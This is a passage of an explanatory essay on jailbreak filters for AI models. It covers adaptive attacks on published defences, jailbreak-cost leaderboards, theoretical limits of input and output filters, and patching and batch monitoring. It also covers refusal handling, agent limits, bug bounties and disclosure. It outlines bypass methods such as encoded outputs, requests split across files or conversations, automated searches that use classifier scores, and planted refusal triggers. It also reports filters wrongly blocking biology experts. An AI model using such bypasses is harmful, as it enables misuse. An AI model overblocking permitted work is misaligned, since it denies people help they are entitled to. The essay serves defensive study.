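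An attacker can also keep trying until something works, then reuse it. Suppose each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. A fixed test will measure a failure rate of about 1%, but an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured the gap between the two kinds of test. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed adaptive attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For example, two defences that try to keep a model's attention on its user's real instructions let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard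 collection, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. McKenzie's group saw a similar jump when it adapted its attack to a layered defence.

Four of the 12 defences were filters. The automated attack beat three of them, including Google's Model Armor and Meta's Prompt Guard, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Prompt Guard had blocked everything in the CISPA team's test, so the two teams must have used different versions or settings.

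Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office instructions, so a lower threshold would also have blocked many legitimate ones.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition and together beat every defence they faced. On a selection of tasks where the researchers compared them with the automated attack, the participants together succeeded on 100% and the automated attack on 69%.

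Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it would be to break in practice, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Their automated attack on the filters also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a company can hide. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, since a filter can stop attackers who just copy an old jailbreak.

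Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It also tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A customer could infer from a good score on this fixed test that a model resists widely known tricks, but could infer much less about how it would handle an attack designed for that model.

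### How current frontier models do

FAR.AI, which took part in McKenzie's study, has tried to estimate how much it costs to break each company's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests run in July on four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

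In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind the ranking, testers "broke" a model if they found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse (chemical, biological or cyber attacks). They searched both at random and with guidance from experts. On the two weaker models, the guided search found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random one. Neither search found any on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

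This is the best available evidence that strong safeguards make a practical difference. An attacker could break two of the four models for the price of a cheap phone, but the same search did not break the other two. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that consists entirely of defences some developers already use, which implies that companies with weaker safeguards could catch up without inventing anything.

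These searches didn't find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but one may still exist. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests in every field would not have counted as universal, though it would be very useful to an attacker. The bypass in Amazon's report might not have counted either.

Cisco reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same month. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that the company's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. This need not contradict FAR.AI's result, because some information about biological weapons is in any encyclopedia, and the 88% maximum doesn't show how the most resistant model did. The article also mentions that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for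 Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A filter can therefore be too strict for experts with an urgent need and still fail to stop other people who keep asking over several turns.

Most models are probably much weaker than the leaders. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a test by the London organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which put 627 requests to each of 134 models. All but two gave some useful help. This result may overstate the problem, because a model seems to have failed if it gave useful help even once. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, which would be about 12 in 627 requests. Users who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time. That difference is more worrying than the overall failure rate, since anyone can claim to be a researcher.

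### Can a filter judge every text by its meaning?

Someone may still find an attack that gets past a filter, however many attacks it has survived. Some computer scientists have asked whether a filter could be complete, meaning that it stops every harmful text without also blocking all harmless text.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give two theoretical reasons why no filter can be complete. The first applies to filters that judge computer programs by what the programs do. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. A filter that had to allow every harmless program and block every harmful one would need such a procedure.

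The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it therefore doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but point out that checking what a program does is hard in practice too. The theorem also rules out only a procedure that is right about every program, so a filter could still be right about nearly all the programs people actually send it, which is the aim of antivirus software.

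Their second result covers texts of limited length, so it is closer to real use. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the answer, and the filter doesn't know which code they are using.
- If a text is forbidden, an encoded copy is forbidden too whenever the reader can decode it.

Under these assumptions, a filter that judges only the output must either allow every text or block every text. Any innocent sentence could be a forbidden one in some code, so a filter that must rule this out can't allow any sentence. In the paper's notation, the set P of allowed texts is either empty or equal to Σⁿ, the set of all texts up to length n.

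The proof is sound, but a practical filter doesn't need to be certain that a text has no hidden meaning. For example, it doesn't need to block a cake recipe just because two people might have agreed that the recipe stands for something else. Models also make mistakes when they encode long texts, though Glukhov and colleagues note that they make fewer when they can run code.

The second assumption matters most. The user has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that reads both the request and the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, may see that instruction. The theorem therefore explains a weakness of filters that read only the output, but it doesn't apply directly to filters that read both. For input filters, Glukhov and colleagues rely instead on the first result, because the instruction might itself be a program whose effect is hard to predict.

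Glukhov and colleagues also point out that users can get around any filter, however well it judges each text, by asking several harmless questions in separate conversations and combining the answers into something forbidden. A developer could prevent this completely only by restricting the model so much that it would no longer be very useful. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use other measures too, such as controlling access and monitoring users.

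### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies want filters that cost much less to run than the main model, but such filters may be less effective. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies an external filter that uses much less computing time than the model and can't see the model's internal workings.

The main theorem relies on an assumption from cryptography that "time-lock puzzles" exist. Anyone can make one quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing time, with no shortcut. The theorem also requires that innocent prompts vary a lot, as real ones do.

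If so, then by the theorem there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which filtering the input fails. The prompts make the model produce harmful output and are about as easy to generate as innocent ones, and any filter that runs much faster than the model fails to tell the two apart. Roughly, this is because the model has time for computations that the filter does not.

Ball and colleagues proved that no method of building fast outside filters will work for every possible model. They constructed a model to prove this, and they haven't shown that Claude or ChatGPT is such a model. They acknowledge that the constructed model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In their abstract, they conclude that developers cannot achieve safety with filters outside a model, which is a broader claim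 than the theorem supports.

Their other theorems replace one assumption with another. Two cover filters with far more computing time, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key. Another covers output filters, including some that run for longer than the model, but its proof constructs the standard of harm along with the model and gives the filter no access to that standard. That assumption suits a business plan whose harmful effects nobody could foresee, but it suits a recipe for a nerve agent less well, because an expert can recognise one. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. They also prove a similar limit for filters that rewrite prompts, if certain kinds of hidden watermark in AI text are possible.

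These results are most relevant to someone who has to filter a model they don't trust and can't inspect. Anthropic is in a better position with Claude because it trained the model and can read its activations. The theorem covers outside filters, not probes that read activations, so it doesn't rule out a working probe that uses little compute, though it doesn't show that one exists.

A company could avoid the problem by making the filter as powerful as the model. But Ball and colleagues point out that this would cost about as much as running the model twice, and the company would then have to make sure the filter was safe. A company that knew how to do that could use the filter as its main model.

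### An attack can exist and still be expensive

Under their assumptions, these theorems prove that a way past the filter exists, but none of them shows how much effort an attacker would need to find it.

A bank card is a simple example. A thief who could try all 10,000 four-digit codes would be certain to find the right one, but the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, which leaves the thief with a 0.03% chance. Most of the protection comes from the limit on guesses.

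AISI's attack was cheap partly because wrong guesses cost almost nothing. If a company banned each account after 100 flags, and half of the 660,000 queries raised one, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. At $10 per account, that would cost $33,000, a hundred times what AISI spent on queries. This is why AISI recommends batch-level monitoring instead of relying only on better classifiers.

A high price would stop most people, but not a government or a rich criminal group. It also protects the model only until one attacker succeeds, because a universal jailbreak can be copied for free. If the attacker who spent $33,000 shared the jailbreak with 1,000 others, the cost would be about $33 per person, and it would keep falling as more people got it, until the developer noticed and changed the filter.

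## How can defenders fix a filter without opening a new target?

Anyone can easily copy a universal jailbreak, so a developer who hears of one has good reason to hurry. But hurried patches tend to block only the reported example or to add something attackers can use. Following a fixed series of steps helps prevent this, and the first is to identify the class of failure behind the report.

Suppose someone reports that a chatbot's filter blocks a harmful request in one file but misses it when the user splits it between two. The filter fails because it scores each file separately while the model reads them together, so it has to read everything the model reads, together. Blocking those two files would be quicker, but the filter would still miss a request split between a file and an email.

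The second step is to list everything the patch adds, including exemptions, messages and testing features. For each item, the developer should ask whether a stranger could influence it and what would happen if they did.

| Part added by the patch | How an outsider might use it | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that reads all the files together | Plant text in one file to get the whole set blocked | Tell the user which file caused the block, so they can remove it |
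| An exemption for files from a popular website | Put a harmful file on that website | Exempt only files that the developer has checked |
| A message naming the exact rule | Map the filter from its messages | Name only the general subject |
| A phrase that triggers a test refusal | Plant the phrase in someone else's document | Use a separate setting in the request |

The safer designs have drawbacks too. Checking individual files takes more work than trusting a website, for instance, and naming the file that caused a block gives a jailbreaker a clue.

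### What "99% blocked" can hide

The third step is to test the patch on attacks that its developers haven't seen, as Apollo Research did for Anthropic's coding agent. A patch might block 99% of attempts that use the reported technique but only 60% of those that use variants of it.

| | Reported technique | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts blocked | 99% | 60% |
| Successes in 1,000 attempts | 10 | 400 |
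| Chance of at least one success in five independent attempts | 5% | 92% |

The developer would probably announce only the 99%. But attackers whose usual method stops working will try something similar, so the 60% is a better guide to how much protection the patch adds.

The patch also raises the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks from 1% to 1.5%. On 1,000,000 harmless requests a day, that means 15,000 wrongful blocks instead of 10,000. If the service also receives 1,000 attacks a day, the patch stops 990 of them at best, or 600 if every attacker switches to a variant. The filter thus wrongly blocks about five to eight more harmless requests for each attack the patch stops. That would be worthwhile if the attackers wanted instructions for a nerve agent, but not if they wanted rude poems.

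An average can also hide who receives those blocks. If 20,000 of the harmless requests come from security professionals, and 4,000 of the 5,000 additional blocks fall on them, their rate of wrongful blocks rises by 20 percentage points, while everyone else's rises by about 0.1. This problem would barely show up in a test on ordinary conversations, so the developer needs to test a separate set of professional requests, preferably written by people who do the work.

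Anthropic followed some of these steps in August 2026 when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic says it rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still "generally" react to harmful and dual-use research, but it published no figure for this. Outsiders need to know both how well a patch blocks harmful requests and how it changes the number of fallbacks. Anthropic published only the fall in fallbacks for this patch and only the share of attacks blocked for the June one.

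### Releasing it in stages

A test of 200 harmless requests can't reliably detect a rise in wrongful blocks from 1% to 1.5%, because the expected number of blocks rises only from two to three. The developer can get a better measurement by letting the new filter score real traffic for a few days without blocking anything, then turning on blocking for 1% of users. If those users send 10,000 harmless requests a day, wrongful blocks should rise from about 100 to 150 a day. Reviewers who read the blocked requests would probably notice the increase within a day or two.

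Missed attacks are harder to count because successful attackers don't report them. The developer has to keep sending test attacks after the release and search the allowed requests for harm that the filter missed.

The developer should also keep the old version ready in case the patch goes wrong. But restoring it would bring back the reported vulnerability, so it helps if the developer can switch off each new part separately. For example, if the patch adds an exemption and a classifier, and the exemption causes problems, the developer can remove the exemption and keep the classifier.

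A staged release leaves most users, and any attackers among them, on the old filter for a while. An attacker with accounts in both groups can also compare the two versions. When a jailbreak is doing serious harm, it makes more sense to block broadly immediately and refine the filter later. Anthropic plans to do this for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. An emergency block should have a review date, or it may stay in place long after the emergency.

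### Patching from a single example

A fast patch can still be broad. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested what a developer could do after seeing one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They had a language model generate up to 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained the filter Llama Guard 2 on these imitations and on ordinary requests.

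On average across three protected models, the training cut the success of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success of variants the filter hadn't seen by 93.6%. Wrongful refusals rose only slightly. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time after the patch, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

The researchers also tried a patch made of text patterns written by a language model. It worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the variants, as pattern matching usually does.

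These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the variants in advance, and nobody tried adaptive attacks against the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the developer made its patches might find ways around them. The method also assumes that the developer learns of a jailbreak soon after someone starts using it, and that the first few successes do little damage. The second assumption is reasonable for a jailbreak that produces swear words, but much less so for one that produces a usable weapon design.

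A UK AISI researcher says in the talk *Safeguards in 2025+* that preventing jailbreaks forever will probably be too hard, and that finding and mitigating them seems more tractable. This approach may struggle against AISI's own automated attack, which AISI describes as a general method rather than a one-off that a developer can patch. If a developer retrained the filter to block one jailbreak, the program could search for another, so the developer needs to stop the search itself.

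### Watching many accounts at once

Batch-level monitoring means looking for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* recommends it because AISI's attack raises many flags during its search.

The simplest response is to close accounts that collect too many flags. If the filter flagged half of AISI's 660,000 queries, lowering the limit from 100 flags per account to 50 would raise the number of accounts the attacker needed from 3,300 to 6,600. Requiring a separate phone number or payment card for each account would also make them harder to open.

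Comparing requests between accounts could stop the search much sooner, because thousands of accounts may send texts that differ only slightly. If the company grouped similar flagged texts and acted after 1,000 of them, whichever accounts they came from, the search would end after about 2,000 queries, or 0.3% of the way through. Grouping leads to mistakes too, because a class of students with the same assignment may also send nearly identical questions.

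A fixed limit on flags would block large shared accounts even if nobody using them did anything wrong. Suppose 2,000 employees share one company account and each sends 20 harmless requests in an eight-hour day. If 1% of these are wrongly flagged, the company collects 400 flags a day and reaches a limit of 50 in about an hour. At the same rate, one person sending 20 requests a day would take 250 days to reach the limit. The service could instead count the share of requests flagged, but attackers could hide harmful requests among harmless ones. A better option is for the company to attach a separate code to each employee's requests, so that the service can block one person without blocking everyone else.

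Automatic account closure also creates a new target. If a company's AI agent keeps reading a web page where a stranger has planted text that triggers the filter, the company could lose its account without doing anything wrong. The service could give less weight to flags caused by web pages and files, but jailbreakers would then have a reason to put their requests there. A person should therefore review the evidence before the service closes a large or long-standing account.

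### Privacy and wrongly closed accounts

To find an attack spread over several weeks, a company has to store what its customers send, so Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic report that called the rule "essential" against attacks spanning several requests, but also a real risk to the business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. OpenAI has instead previewed a safety system for eligible business customers that doesn't require it to retain their data.

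Anthropic has since announced a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets businesses keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse over a rolling period and sends warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs.

This should work well for a bank whose employee's login has been stolen, since the bank will want to catch the thief. It would work less well if the customer were the attacker, because the attacker would receive the warnings. Keeping each customer's logs separate may also make it harder to spot an attack spread across several customers. Anthropic plans to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026. Until then, it lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any retention, which gives up a protection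 it had called essential.

Monitoring also leads to wrongly closed accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. More than one appeal in ten succeeded, but only about 0.4% of bans were reversed.

Neither percentage is the true error rate. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, but some of them may give up or open a new account instead. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, such as signing up from an unsupported country, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurately it detects attacks. Even so, 42,000 reversals in six months show that appeals are worth having. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users can log in to appeal, and those on its individual plans can also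 export their data, which makes a mistaken ban less harmful.

### When a refusal means "no verdict"

Businesses that use AI models to check documents have to handle refusals safely too. GuardBreaker's planted text works only on a scanner that treats a refusal as a pass, but developers can easily build one by accident. Anthropic warns developers that a refusal arrives with the same status code as any successful response. When a developer submits requests as a batch, the results list a refused request as "succeeded".

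If a company uses a model to check 1,000 contracts overnight and the model refuses to read 12 of them, the log may still show 1,000 successes and no errors. A program that holds back only the contracts the model flags as dangerous will then approve the 12 unread contracts.

Besides "safe" and "unsafe", the program needs a third result, "no verdict". It should cover refusals, garbled answers and answers that stop halfway, because none of them shows whether the document is safe. When there is no verdict, the program should hold the document and start another check.

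Anthropic recommends retrying a refused request with a different model, since the same one will usually refuse again. But if the second model is weaker, an attacker can plant text that triggers a refusal in a document so that the weaker model judges it. A person or a tool that doesn't use a language model should therefore also check any document the fallback model rates as safe before it is released.

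The company should also count refusals separately from errors. A sudden jump in refusals may come from planted triggers or from a patch by the AI company that blocks too much.

### Limits the model can't override

An AI agent can do harm when filters miss an attack, so developers also need to limit what the agent can do. They can write the limit into the agent's instructions or enforce it outside the model's control.

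Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer emails and issue refunds, and the developer instructs it never to refund more than $100. A customer's email might contain a forged message from the manager authorising $5,000. The agent will probably follow the developer's instruction, but both the instruction and the forgery reach it as text, and it could follow the wrong one. If the payment system rejects every refund above $100, the forged message can't produce a $5,000 payment even if the agent accepts it, because the payment system never reads the email.

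This works only if the limit covers the harm itself, not just one way of causing it. The attacker could ask for fifty refunds of $100, so the shop also needs daily limits for each customer and for the agent as a whole. OpenAI's first restriction on the web addresses ChatGPT could open was also enforced outside the model's instructions, but Radware got around it because the restriction covered only altered addresses.

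The agent also becomes less useful. A customer who is owed $140 for a broken lamp now has to wait for a person. If the company gets 2,000 refund requests a day and 5% are above the limit, staff have to handle 100 of them. Raising the limit to $200 would reduce their work but double what an attacker could take in one refund. An agent that can email only addresses inside the company can't leak a file to a stranger by email, but it also can't reply to a new customer.

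Firm limits are most worthwhile for actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments, deleting records or publishing. An instruction and a log may be enough for actions that are easy to reverse. Anthropic's coding agent similarly edits project files without a check but sends most commands to a judge model.

A limit can become a target if it stops the whole agent. An attacker could interrupt the shop's service by sending emails that lead the agent to attempt forbidden refunds until it shuts down. Where possible, the system should reject only the forbidden refund and let the agent continue serving other customers.

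### Paying people to find jailbreaks

Developers need to know about a weakness before they can patch it, and bug bounties help by rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses and report them privately. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the company pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to its test questions on biological threats. Accepted participants can attack a free copy of its latest system, and they also help Anthropic test whether its monitoring detects them.

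Some bug bounties cover filters that the public can't use yet, which lets developers fix holes before any attacker has seen the filter. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one for an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers.

Bounties find weaknesses, as Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 showed. A bounty that finds none is weaker evidence that a filter is secure, since outside experts broke a test design that Anthropic's paid testers had not. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI think bounties could be useful for AI safeguards, as they are for ordinary software. According to Professional Security, the two bodies also warn that a company may mishandle reports if it hasn't prepared for them.

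*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Rich Barton-Cooper emailed the developer xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

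They also object to the confidentiality agreements that both companies require for bounties on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. If the same jailbreak works on another company's model, the finder may not be free to warn that company.

Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding at a time coordinated with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, so whether researchers can earn a reward or share their findings depends on the subject they study.

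### Who should learn what, and when?

Vague refusals slow down attackers, but they also leave honest users guessing why they were refused. A service can partly avoid this conflict by giving different people different amounts of detail. It could tell any user whose request it blocks that it did so and name the general subject, give exact reasons only to customers whose identity and work it has verified, and show the filter's scores to nobody. A verified hospital laboratory could then get a mistaken refusal corrected without other users learning exactly what the filter blocks. Verified accounts would become more attractive to thieves, so they would need closer monitoring.

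Publishing a weakness creates a similar conflict, because a description that helps other developers protect their models can also help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose delaying publication. The researcher would report the jailbreak privately, and the developer would have a limited time to fix it. The researcher could then publish a general description of the jailbreak without the full prompts or harmful answers. Under older norms in software security, the delay was usually a few months.

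They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive the reports, grade them by a shared standard and alert every affected company at once. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its models, making reports harder to ignore. Because the clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, it would need very good security.

Delaying publication works best when a fix is possible. UK AISI's automated attack has no simple fix, so waiting a few months would not have made the full method safe to publish. UK AISI described only the general idea in public, which alerted other developers to the need for batch-level monitoring but also revealed to attackers that such an attack was possible. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, given how hard the attack is to reproduce.
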